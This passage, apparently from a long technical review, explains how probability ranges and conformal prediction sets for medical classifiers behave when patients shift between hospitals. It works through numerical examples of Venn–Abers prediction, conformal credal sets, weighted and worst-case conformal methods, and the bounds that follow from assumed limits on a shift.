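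Suppose one network gives a familiar patient virtual counts of 1 for disease and 98 for no disease, and another gives 3 and 96. Adding one to each count before normalizing gives disease probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.04, so "no disease" alone has at least 95% probability under both networks. For an unfamiliar patient, the counts might be 0.01 and 0.02 in one network and 0.02 and 0.01 in the other, which makes both disease probabilities almost exactly 0.5. A label set with 95% probability now has to include both diagnoses, but the range of disease probabilities has narrowed from a width of 0.02 to 0.005.

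The networks give similar outputs because each one outputs equal probabilities when it lacks evidence. Local relative likelihood instead gives the vacuous range from 0 to 1. The two approaches differ in the same way as assigning an untested coin a probability of 0.5 and assigning it that full range. Caprio and colleagues partly deal with the problem by withholding a prediction when total uncertainty is too high, and total uncertainty is near its maximum when all the networks output 0.5. A doctor would then get a warning, but it would be triggered by total uncertainty rather than by the width of the range.

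Their other method uses a single evidential network and turns its prediction into a range by multiplying and dividing the odds by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2.58, which a later revision of the paper uses as an illustration, a disease probability of 0.2 becomes a range of 0.09 to 0.39. As with decalibration, patients with the same prediction get the same range. But an evidential network's predictions move towards 0.5 for unfamiliar patients, and a prediction of 0.5 gives a range of 0.28 to 0.72. The range therefore widens for these patients, up to a maximum width of 0.44, however unfamiliar they are.

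In the revision, Caprio and colleagues choose the factor by comparing the ranges with those of a reference model, such as their own set of evidential networks. They prove that, if the calibration inputs and new inputs are exchangeable, there is a limit on how far the ranges fall short of the reference on average. The comparison needs no labels, so hospital B could do it with its own undiagnosed patients. The resulting ranges would be close to the reference model's ranges at B, but those could be wrong.

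The shift tests named in the December 2025 abstract can't show whether the regions expand by the right amount. For example, Caprio and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them images of clothing. No digit is the correct label for a shoe, so coverage can't be measured. Coverage can be measured for patients at hospital B, who do have correct diagnoses, but only if some of those diagnoses are available.

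## Which probability intervals carry a calibration guarantee, and does it survive shift?

Most of the ranges described so far have no calibration guarantee, but Venn–Abers prediction and conformal credal sets do have guarantees. Venn–Abers prediction outputs two probabilities, one of which is calibrated. A conformal credal set contains the true distribution of the label with a chosen probability. Both guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, so neither holds in general for a patient at hospital B when the calibration data come from hospital A.

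### Adding the new patient twice

Venn–Abers prediction relies on isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls. Here the curve converts a classifier's score into a disease rate, so a higher score can't mean a lower risk. Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, introduced the method, and Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, made it faster by training the classifier only once. The faster version works like this:

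1. Set aside labelled patients from hospital A on whom the classifier did not train, and record its score for each.
2. Compute the new patient's score.
3. Add the new patient to the calibration data as healthy (label 0), fit isotonic regression, and read off the fitted value at the patient's score. This is p₀.
4. Change the new patient's label to sick (label 1) and fit again. The fitted value is now p₁.
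5. Report the range from p₀ to p₁. The first is always lower.

Suppose four calibration patients have scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, and the second and fourth are sick. The new patient scores 0.2. If the new patient counts as healthy, the labels in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, with 1 for sick. The sick patient at 0.15 comes before two healthy ones, which would make the curve fall, so isotonic regression merges these three patients and gives them their average label, 1/3. If the new patient counts as sick, the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the merged group averages 2/3. The range is therefore 1/3 to 2/3. With thousands of calibration patients, one extra label usually changes the average very little, so the range is narrow.

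### What the theorem guarantees

A forecast P is perfectly calibrated for an outcome Y if E(Y | P) = P, which is the earlier definition of calibration in other symbols. Vovk and Petej's theorem concerns a selector S, a random variable that equals 0 or 1 and picks one end of the range. If the calibration patients and the new patient are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a selector for which P_S is perfectly calibrated. The proof uses the patient's true label as the selector, S = Y, so it picks p₁ for sick patients and p₀ for healthy ones:

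1. Take the calibration patients and the new patient together, all with their true labels, and forget which one is new.
2. Fit isotonic regression to the whole collection. The curve is the same whichever patient is new. It sorts the patients into groups, and each group's fitted value is the share of its members who are sick.
3. Every patient in the collection is equally likely to be the new one. If the new patient belongs to a group in which 30% are sick, the chance that the new patient is sick is 30%.
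4. The selected end of the range comes from exactly this fit, because it uses the true label. It is therefore calibrated.

Only the third step needs an assumption about the data, and exchangeability is enough. The more general theorem in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) also assumes exchangeability.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can tell which end is calibrated until the diagnosis is known. In Jürgens and colleagues' test, the choice of values inside the ranges could depend on a patient's findings, but here it depends on the diagnosis itself. Even the uninformative range from 0 to 1 satisfies the guarantee, since its selected end is 0 for every healthy patient and 1 for every sick one. The theorem is mainly useful when p₀ and p₁ are close, because both are then nearly calibrated.

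It also implies that the overall disease rate lies between the expected lower and upper probabilities. This result doesn't involve the selector, and it means the ranges satisfy Höltgen's count on average. Vovk and Petej also prove a partial converse. Under mild conditions, any method that ignores the order of its data and has this kind of calibrated selection must include the two probabilities of a Venn predictor, the wider class to which Venn–Abers predictors belong.

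### The true probability can lie outside the range

The Venn–Abers theorem doesn't imply that the range contains a patient's true probability, because the range describes the disease rate among patients whom the classifier scores alike. Suppose the classifier gives every patient the same score and 30 of 99 calibration patients are sick. Isotonic regression then puts everyone in one group. Adding a healthy patient gives 30/100 and adding a sick one gives 31/100, so every new patient gets a range of 0.30 to 0.31. Suppose also that half of A's patients carry a gene variant that the classifier ignores, and that carriers have a risk of 0.5 while the others have a risk of 0.1. The theorem still holds, but the range contains no patient's true probability.

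A general guarantee that an interval contains the true probability would be far more demanding. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) cites a theorem for inputs that almost never repeat exactly, such as detailed patient records. For such inputs, covering the expected outcome given the inputs is as hard as covering the outcome itself. A disease outcome is 0 or 1, so intervals with this guarantee would have to reach 0 or 1 for most patients.

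The range from 0.30 to 0.31 is also too narrow to express uncertainty about hospital A's own disease rate, because its width shows only how much one more label would change the fit. With 30 sick patients out of 99, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. If chance had put 39 sick patients in the calibration sample, every new patient would have received the range 0.39 to 0.40, even if A's true rate were 0.3. The theorem permits this because its guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new patients.

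### When the disease rate changes

If hospital B uses the same classifier and 60% of its patients are sick, every patient still gets a range of 0.30 to 0.31. These ranges correspond to 30 or 31 sick patients out of 100, but about 60 will be sick. The proof fails at its third step because a patient from B is more likely to be sick than a random member of the collection.

More calibration data from A would make matters worse, because the range would narrow but be just as wrong at B. In this example the width is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration patients. With 9,999 patients, 3,000 of them sick, the range would shrink to 0.3000 to 0.3001.

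When the classifier gives different scores, the fast version uses the calibration data to fix a range for every possible score, so a patient at B with a score of 0.2 gets the same range as a patient at A with that score. The range widens where calibration scores are sparse. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring calibration patients form one group and 18 of them are sick. A new patient who scores above all of them gets a range from 18/21 to 1, or 0.86 to 1. But B's patients can have ordinary scores and unusual risks, and the width of their ranges would not show this.

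Vovk and Petej's original version may do better for unfamiliar patients because it retrains the classifier with the new patient included, once labeled healthy and once labeled sick. They point out that p₀ and p₁ can be far apart even in a very large dataset if the classifier is so flexible that it relies on only the few most similar patients. A patient unlike any at A could therefore get a wide range. But the hospital would have to train the classifier twice for every patient, and the range would still be misleading under label shift, when B's patients resemble those at A.

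### A test on heart-rhythm recordings

On data without a shift, Venn–Abers prediction often improves calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five correction methods to 21 types of classifier on tabular data. Venn–Abers prediction reduced log-loss, a strictly proper score, by 14.2% on average, the most of any method, but it helped in only 63% of cases, and some of the strongest classifiers tended to get worse. The comparison includes the effect of setting aside training data for calibration. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) reports considerable improvements for two networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

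Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tested the method on the same task under an artificial shift. A network classified 25-second pulse recordings from wearable sensors. The calibration data came from 34 people, and the test data were 15,377 recordings from 24 others. Bench created the shift by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 to signals scaled between 0 and 1.

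The study doesn't evaluate ranges directly, because Bench collapses each one into a single probability:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

This formula turns the range from 0.30 to 0.31 into 0.307 and the range from 0.1 to 0.4 into 0.308, so the difference in width almost disappears. Bench writes that the collapsed probabilities keep their validity guarantee when the data are exchangeable, but Vovk and colleagues state that merging the two probabilities loses it. The results therefore show how recalibrated single probabilities behave, but not whether the ranges widened under noise.

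On clean recordings, recalibration reduced ECE from 0.087 to 0.059. Under noise of 0.3, Bench found that the recalibrated probabilities became less reliable, and the error counts indicate by how much. In the next table, a prediction is positive if its probability is at least 0.5.

| Recordings | False positives | Missed cases | Positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 409 | 3,464 | 85% |
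| Noise 0.1 | 1,806 | 3,299 | 58% |
| Noise 0.3 | 3,746 | 2,867 | 44% |
| Noise 0.6 | 8,892 | 423 | 38% |

If the probabilities had been calibrated, at least half of the positive predictions would have been right at every noise level. At a noise level of 0.3, only 44% were right. At 0.6, the network flagged 93% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation and 93% of those without it, so its predictions no longer distinguished between the two.

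Bench also tested whether the probabilities could still help a clinic decide which predictions to discard. The first rule discarded the predictions closest to 0.5. The second discarded those with the highest expected cost, where a false positive cost $690 and a missed case cost between $1,123 and $2,471, depending on the patient's stroke risk. The table gives the change in total cost from using the second rule instead of the first, summarised over different shares of discarded predictions.

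| Cost of a missed case | Clean | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,123 | −3.5% | −0.1% | +0.5% | 0.0% |
| $1,662 | −8.1% | −3.3% | −3.8% | −0.2% |
| $2,471 | −13.2% | −10.9% | −12.9% | −0.5% |

Filtering by expected cost helped most when missed cases were much more expensive than false positives, and stopped helping when the noise was severe. Much of the saving came from the cost-based rule flagging patients at a lower probability, 0.22 instead of 0.5 in the bottom row. When both rules used 0.5, the savings in that row fell to 5.5% on clean recordings and 5.0% under noise of 0.3. That noise raised costs by about a third under either rule, far more than the filter saved.

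Bench describes the cost model as a toy. It assigns no cost to discarded predictions, because it assumes the wearer can repeat the measurement, and it assigns the cost of a year's stroke risk to every missed 25-second recording. The statistical intervals around the savings reflect variation between recordings rather than between the 24 people, so they probably understate how much the results could differ in another group.

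### Other losses and numerical outcomes

Van der Laan and Alaa extend the method from two labels to any outcome and to many loss functions. For every possible outcome of the new case, their algorithm adds the case to the calibration data with that outcome, recalibrates the model and records the new prediction. Under exchangeability and some technical conditions, the set of recorded predictions contains a calibrated one, which is the prediction based on the true outcome. With squared error, a prediction is calibrated if it equals the average outcome among cases that receive that prediction. With quantile loss, the procedure produces a form of conformal prediction interval. Another version provides calibration within chosen subgroups, such as age bands.

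The guarantee holds for any recalibration method that sorts cases into bins and gives each bin its own best-fitting prediction, but the choice of bins strongly affects the width of the set. The set contains every possible outcome if each calibration case has its own bin. Putting all cases in a single bin makes the set narrow but gives every patient nearly the same prediction.

Petej and Vovk provide a simpler procedure for numerical outcomes. If all outcomes lie between known limits, it is enough to add the new case once with the lowest possible outcome and once with the highest. For example, suppose a model predicts the same length of stay for everyone, 99 calibration patients stayed five days on average, and every stay must last between 0 and 30 days. The two fits give 495/100 and 525/100, so the range for the expected stay is 4.95 to 5.25 days, though an individual stay can fall far outside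 it.

Without known limits on the outcome, this method would return an infinite range. Petej and Vovk therefore clip the most extreme calibration outcomes to less extreme values and prove calibration for a similarly clipped version of the new outcome. With 99 calibration cases and the mildest clipping, this version equals the real outcome with at least 98% probability. When they merged the ranges into single predictions, the improvement over the original models' predictions was "not as significant as we had hoped" and disappeared on smaller datasets. Their theorems require independent draws from one distribution, so extending the method to numerical outcomes adds no protection against shift.

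### Credal sets that cover the label distribution

Conformal credal sets come closer to what a doctor might want from a range, because they aim to contain the label distribution of the individual case. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, apply conformal prediction to distributions instead of labels:

1. Collect calibration cases whose label distribution is known, for example from the votes of many annotators.
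2. Measure how far each known distribution is from the classifier's output. With two labels, this can be the difference between the two disease probabilities.
3. Sort the distances and choose a threshold as in ordinary conformal prediction.
4. For a new case, keep every distribution whose distance from the classifier's output is within the threshold.

If the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.15, an output of 0.2 becomes a range of 0.05 to 0.35. As in ordinary conformal prediction, exchangeability ensures that the range contains the new case's label distribution at least 90% of the time, on average over cases. The distances may be larger at hospital B. In the earlier example of label shift, the correct probability rose from 0.2 to 0.36 when the disease became twice as common, just outside this range.

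Ordinary diagnoses are a poor substitute for label distributions in the first step. Suppose that 99 calibration patients all have a true probability of 0.2, that the classifier outputs exactly 0.2 for each, and that 20 of them are sick. If only the diagnoses are available, each patient's "distribution" is 1 or 0, so the distance is 0.8 for the sick and 0.2 for the healthy. The 90th smallest distance is 0.8, so the range is 0 to 1 even though the classifier is perfect. If 50 annotators labelled each case, and each chose "disease" with probability 0.2, the threshold would typically be about 0.1 and the range about 0.1 to 0.3. Only the calibration cases need such detailed labels. As Javanmardi and colleagues point out, the classifier can train on ordinary ones.

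Their simulations show the same pattern. They drew 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels per case from known distributions and used the observed shares for calibration. The sets covered the true distributions at the target rate in almost every setting, even with one label per case, but the thresholds shrank as the number of labels grew. They also tested real annotations of 3,113 sentence pairs, for each of which 100 people judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Average coverage of the vote shares met the target, but set size varied widely with the distance measure.

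Calibration on vote shares guarantees coverage only of vote shares. To cover the underlying distribution, Javanmardi and colleagues assume that annotation noise changes a case's distance by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The hospital then runs the method at a stricter miss rate, (α − δ)/(1 − δ), and adds ε to the threshold. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rate is about 0.053. How to choose ε and δ in practice remains an open problem.

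Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, prove a similar guarantee for covering the distribution produced by a particular way of combining annotators' opinions. The same annotators should label the calibration and test cases. Moving to hospital B can therefore also break the guarantee because B's radiologists may disagree with A's about identical scans. In tests on 1,947 skin cases and 3,000 photographs, randomly split into calibration and test cases, coverage of the annotated distributions matched its target.

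Caprio and colleagues score a candidate distribution by the average probability that the classifier gives to labels drawn from it, and keep candidates that score above a threshold. If the classifier outputs 0.2 for disease, a candidate with disease probability q scores 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. At a threshold of 0.5, the range for q is 0 to 0.5. The score is highest at q = 0, so the range for this patient starts at 0 whatever the threshold, unless it is empty. With more labels, every non-empty set still includes a distribution that gives one label probability 1. They present two skin cases in which this happens and conclude that all the uncertainty is epistemic. But the scoring method guarantees that the set will include such a distribution in every case, so its presence is not evidence about those two patients.

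Caprio and colleagues turn a credal set into a label set by listing enough labels to have probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. The label set then covers the true label with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is about 90% when α and δ are both 5%. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also builds conformal label sets from credal sets, including credal sets from ensembles.

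### Replacing the equal chances

The proofs for Venn–Abers prediction and conformal credal sets assume that the new patient is equally likely to be any member of the collection. Under covariate shift the chances are unequal, but the hospital can calculate them if it knows how much more common each kind of patient is at B than at A. Let w(x) be this ratio for patients with findings x. Given the whole collection, patient i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ). A weighted isotonic regression, in which each group's fitted value is the weighted share of sick patients, then restores the third step of the Venn–Abers proof. Weighted conformal prediction makes the corresponding change to conformal thresholds.

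Suppose the 99 calibration patients with equal scores consist of 60 young patients, 6 of them sick, and 39 old patients, 24 of them sick. The ratio of old to young patients is four times as high at B as at A, so each old patient gets a weight of 4 and each young patient a weight of 1. For a new old patient, the total weight is 60 + 4 × 39 + 4 = 220, of which the sick calibration patients contribute 6 + 4 × 24 = 102. Adding the new patient as healthy gives 102/220 and adding them as sick gives 106/220, so the range moves from 0.30–0.31 to 0.46–0.48.

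This range is right for B only if young and old patients have the same risks there as at A. If 60% of both groups were sick at B, the weights and the range would not change.

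## What must be assumed about a shift to guarantee a range?

Reweighting gives the right range only under covariate shift. A hospital that can't assume covariate shift can instead assume a stated limit on how much B differs from A. Simple formulas then turn the classifier's 0.2 into a range that must contain the probability at B, provided that 0.2 is correct at A and the shift stays within the limit.

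### From the size of a shift to a range

Let p = 0.2 be the probability of disease at A for patients with certain findings, and let q be the probability at B for patients with the same findings. There are several ways to limit how far apart p and q can be.

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the distance between the distributions before and after the shift is at most δ, an event with probability p before the shift has a probability q between p − δ and p + δ after it, with the range cut off at 0 and 1. For p = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the range is 0.1 to 0.3.

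A contamination model assumes that a share 1 − ε of B's patients follow the same distribution as A's, while the rest may follow any distribution. If r is the probability of disease among the rest, then:

q = (1 − ε)p + εr

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, q lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε. With ε = 0.1, the range is 0.18 to 0.28. The earlier bound for unfamiliar patients has the same form. Hospital B could count its unfamiliar patients, but not the patients who look familiar but have a different risk.

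A density ratio compares how common something is at B with how common it is at A. Suppose that this ratio lies between 1/L and L for both outcomes, disease and no disease:

1. Disease is at most L times as common at B, so q ≤ Lp.
2. The absence of disease is at least 1/L times as common, so 1 − q ≥ (1 − p)/L. This means that q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)/L.
3. Both limits apply, so the upper probability is min(Lp, 1 − (1 − p)/L).
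4. Exchanging the two outcomes gives the lower probability, max(p/L, 1 − L(1 − p)).

With L = 2, the upper probability is the smaller of 0.4 and 0.6, and the lower is the larger of 0.1 and −0.6. The range is therefore 0.1 to 0.4.

The assumptions behave very differently for other values of p:

| Probability at A | Total variation at most 0.1 | Contamination of 10% | Density ratio from 1/2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
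| 0.001 | 0 to 0.101 | 0.0009 to 0.1009 | 0.0005 to 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.8 to 0.95 |

For a very rare disease, the first two assumptions allow the risk to rise about a hundredfold, while a limited density ratio allows it only to double. When the risk is 0.5, a limited density ratio gives the widest range. A faulty assay that affects some of B's patients is closer to contamination, and a moderate change in prevalence is closer to a limited density ratio.

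If A's records give only a range for p, the hospital can apply the formulas to both ends of that range. With L = 2, a source range of 0.15 to 0.25 becomes 0.075 to 0.5.

All these calculations assume a limit on the shift among patients with the same findings. A limit on the shift between whole populations constrains any one patient's probability much less. If patients with these findings make up 1% of A's population, a total-variation distance of 0.1 is enough to replace all of them, so their range is 0 to 1. Contamination of 10% could fall entirely on this group, which gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.93. The density-ratio limit gives a narrower range of 0.06 to 0.5. Sick patients with these findings could become twice as common while healthy ones become half as common, or the reverse, so the odds can change by a factor of up to L² = 4 in either direction. The original formulas still apply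 to the overall disease rate, if that is 0.2 at A.

In each case, the permitted distributions form a convex set around the source distribution, so an ambiguity set is a credal set whose size the analyst has assumed.

### Weighting by a known density ratio

Conformal methods for shifted data rest on similar assumptions, but they guarantee sets of outcomes, not ranges of probability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced weighted conformal prediction. It requires labelled patients from A and the density ratio w(x) for each patient's findings x. For 90% coverage of the true outcome, it works like this:

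1. Give each calibration patient the weight w(xᵢ) and the new patient the weight w(x), then divide all the weights by their total.
2. Place the new patient's weight at an infinite score, since the true score is unknown.
3. Go up the sorted scores until the accumulated weight reaches 90%, and use the score at that point as the threshold.

If covariate shift holds and the ratio is correct, the sets contain the true outcome for at least 90% of B's patients on average.

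The second step can make the threshold infinite. If the new patient has more than 10% of the total weight, the calibration patients have less than 90%, so the set contains every possible outcome. In the earlier example, 60 young patients had a weight of 1 and 39 old patients a weight of 4, for a total of 216. A new patient with weight w gets an infinite threshold if w/(216 + w) is more than 0.1, which happens when w is above 24. Such a patient's group is common at B and very rare at A, so A's records contain little evidence about it.

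Uneven weights also make a calibration sample less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard approximation for the number of equally weighted patients that would be worth as much:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, this is 216²/684, so the 99 patients count as about 68. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss can be unavoidable. The paper constructs a case in which the target contains only one kind of input and the density ratio is known. In that case, no rule for setting the threshold from source data can make its worst-case coverage error shrink faster than √((1 + χ²)/m), where m is the number of calibration cases and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how uneven the weights are. Weighted calibration achieves this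 rate. If the target's only kind of patient makes up 1% of the source, then 1 + χ² = 100, and 10,000 calibration patients count as 100, which is the number of them who are of that kind.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs. They created covariate shift by resampling the test cases with known probabilities, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between repetitions, about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

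In practice, a hospital has to estimate the ratio. It can do this without diagnoses by training a second classifier to tell A's patients from B's and using the odds that a patient comes from B as the weight. On the wing sections, weights from two such classifiers each gave 91.0% coverage. One of them, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from the target, which would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Its intervals were still occasionally much longer. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in estimated weights. The wing data also have only five inputs, far fewer than a scan contains.

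### Protection against the worst case

Other methods protect against every target within a chosen distance of the source. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues that uses f-divergences. An f-divergence averages a function f of the density ratio over the source distribution. With f(t) = (t − 1)², it is the chi-squared divergence.

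The method requires labelled source data and a radius ρ, the largest divergence it should allow for. Suppose that a threshold covers a share β of true outcomes at A but only a share z at B. The smallest chi-squared divergence that can cause this drop is (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)). Coverage at B is therefore at least:

β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

For this to equal 90% when ρ = 0.1, β has to be about 0.961. The hospital would use the score that covers 96.1% of A's patients, so the label sets would be larger than ordinary ones. When ρ = 1, it would need the score that covers 99.2%. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if some kind of patient occurs at B but never at A, so no finite ρ allows for a shift from a hospital that treats only adults to one that treats children.

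Aolaritei and colleagues use Lévy–Prokhorov sets to avoid this restriction. Their sets have two parameters. Every score may change by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores may then change by any amount. The worst-case threshold for coverage 1 − α is:

(source score at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε

Suppose 90% of A's calibration patients score at most 0.6 and 95% score at most 0.72. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.82, apart from a small sample-size correction. "Disease" scores 0.8 for the patient with a disease probability of 0.2, so the list now includes both "disease" and "no disease".

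Setting ε to zero gives a total-variation limit. At 90% coverage, a limit of 0.1 or more makes the prediction set include every possible outcome, because the 10% of scores that may change could all rise above any threshold. The same distance gave a useful range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the probability itself. If the true shift is larger than the assumed one, each extra percentage point of changed scores can lower coverage by a percentage point. A hospital that assumes ρ = 0.05 but faces a shift of 0.15 could have only 80% coverage.

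In tests on handwritten digits and photographs, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to the images and changed up to 5% of the test labels. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew. Their Lévy–Prokhorov method and the chi-squared method both kept at least 90% coverage. The two methods gave sets of similar size on the photographs, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were smaller on the digits. However, the researchers set ρ to the share of labels they had changed, tuned the chi-squared radius for each test, and chose the factor that converts image noise into ε because it gave enough coverage. Hospital B would not know any of these values in advance.

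Aolaritei and colleagues also used wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, a shift that nobody had designed. Many combinations of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage, and the most efficient ones produced prediction sets containing about 7 of the 182 possible labels. Finding those combinations required the target labels, and they leave automatic estimation of the parameters to future work.

### Training a model to reduce the loss of coverage

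A different approach changes the model so that the shift does less damage. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift*, study numerical outcomes and start from this bound:

coverage gap ≤ √(2DW)

The coverage gap is the absolute difference between actual and requested coverage. W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target scores, and D is the highest density of the source scores. The bound can be very loose. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and W is 0.0384, so the bound allows a gap of 28 percentage points. The total-variation distance is 0.04, which limits the gap to 4 points, and the gap is exactly 4 points when the requested coverage is 90%.

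They prefer the Wasserstein distance mainly because it works well as a training objective. Their method needs labelled data from several source environments. It weights the calibration cases to correct for covariate shift and trains the model to keep the remaining distances between the environments' scores small. A setting controls how much weight training gives this goal relative to accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on six datasets about wing noise, traffic speeds and influenza. Averaged over requested coverage levels from 10% to 90%, the coverage gap was 3.2% and the prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. Neither figure is a guarantee, and most of those coverage levels would be too low to be useful in a hospital. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction gave even smaller sets, but their coverage was further from the requested level.

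One version has guaranteed coverage of 90% minus the largest gap at any source environment, so a 5-point gap would give a guarantee of 85%. Its sets were on average 26.9% smaller than those of the worst-case method at the same reduced level. They were smaller on four datasets, about the same on one and larger on another.

Both the guaranteed version and the worst-case method assume the target is a mixture of the sources. A threshold that covers 90% of outcomes at every source also covers 90% in any mixture of them. The assumption fails if B uses a scanner that none of the source hospitals has.

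### Bounds from unlabelled target data

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses unlabelled target cases instead of the assumed radius. The true label's score is unknown, but the classifier scores every possible label, so the true score must lie between the lowest and the highest, which are 0.2 and 0.8 for the patient at B. Across all the target cases, the lowest scores form one distribution and the highest form another. The distribution of true scores lies between them, and the two give an upper limit on the coverage gap. The method then weights the source calibration cases to make this limit as small as possible.

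The limit applies to the gap averaged over all coverage levels, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage when a hospital requests 90%. A variant uses closer limits, based on random labels and on labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities. These limits usually, but not always, lie on either side of the true distribution.

The table shows results for wildlife photographs and for severely distorted images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels. The target was 90% coverage of the true label.

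| Source of the threshold | Wildlife: coverage | Wildlife: labels per set | Distorted images: coverage | Distorted images: labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data, uncorrected | 79.6% | 24 | 29.8% | 3 |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3% | 26 | 48.2% | 29 |
| Optimal transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2% | 38 | 74.7% | 151 |
| Optimal transport, closer limits | 88.2% | 46 | 84.0% | 266 |
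| Best possible correction | 90.0% | 52 | 89.7% | 339 |

Both versions recovered much of the lost coverage, but neither reached 90%. Even the best possible correction needed 339 labels on the distorted images, because the classifier had become so inaccurate. The estimated density ratio did far worse than on the wing sections, which suggests that weights are much harder to estimate for images than for five inputs. When there is little or no shift, the optimal-transport correction can give worse coverage than the unchanged source threshold.

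### Where does the radius come from?

A's labelled records and B's undiagnosed patients can't determine a radius on their own, because they are consistent with either a small or a large shift. But they can show that a radius is too small. If 20% of B's patients have findings that never occur at A, the total-variation distance between the populations is at least 0.2, and the density ratio of B to A has no finite bound.

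Assumptions about a shift can also come from experience with other hospitals. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) build a credal set from several labelled datasets, each from a different environment. In one version, they fit a distribution to each dataset, allow a share ε of it to be replaced by any other distribution, and take all mixtures of the results. If pᵢ is an event's fitted probability in environment i, its lower probability is the smallest (1 − ε)pᵢ across the environments, and its upper probability is the largest (1 − ε)pᵢ + ε. If three hospitals have disease probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for similar patients, and ε = 0.1, the range is 0.09 to 0.46.

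Another of their constructions can give much wider ranges. It takes the highest probability that any environment gives to each outcome, then divides these values by the largest of them. In an example with three outcomes and four datasets, the highest probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so dividing by 0.8 gives upper probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The size of the set therefore depends on the choice of construction as well as on the data from the environments.

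Caprio and colleagues then prove limits on a model's error rate. In the simplest case, the researcher picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on n labelled cases, from a finite list of H candidates that includes a perfect one. The labelled cases come from a member P of the credal set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under P is at most:

(log H + log(1/δ)) / n

This is a classical bound, and the credal set can make it tighter. For any other member of the set, the limit increases by η, the largest total-variation distance between two members, because the probability of a mistake, like that of any event, can change by at most η, just as 0.2 became 0.1 to 0.3. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the classical limit is about 1%. If hospitals in the set have disease rates of 0.1 and 0.4, η is at least 0.3, so the limit for another hospital is at least 31%. More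 labelled patients would reduce the 1% but not the 30% added by η.

In the theorems, the labelled cases come from the new environment, and the older datasets only determine the credal set. The result also applies to a model trained at hospital A and used at hospital B, if both hospitals' data distributions belong to the set. Caprio and colleagues assume that they do and leave a probabilistic guarantee of this to future work. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

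### Predicting the unmeasured shift from the measured one

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for a pattern in how real environments differ. They used 680 studies from two projects in which research groups at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they used all the data from one (the source) and only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views, from the other (the target) to predict the target's experimental result. They then compared the prediction with the real result.

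Prediction intervals that corrected for the participants' characteristics contained the target's result less than the intended 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals that ignored the shift. Some of the difference in results therefore came from people with the same recorded characteristics responding differently from one site to another.

Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two shifts. They calculated the measured shift as the root mean square of the differences between the sites' averages for each characteristic, in standard deviations at the source. They calculated the unmeasured shift as the average difference between the target's outcomes and the source's predictions, also in standard deviations. The unmeasured shift was smaller than the measured one for most pairs of sites. The scaling was essential because other measures either hid this pattern or led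 to much wider intervals.

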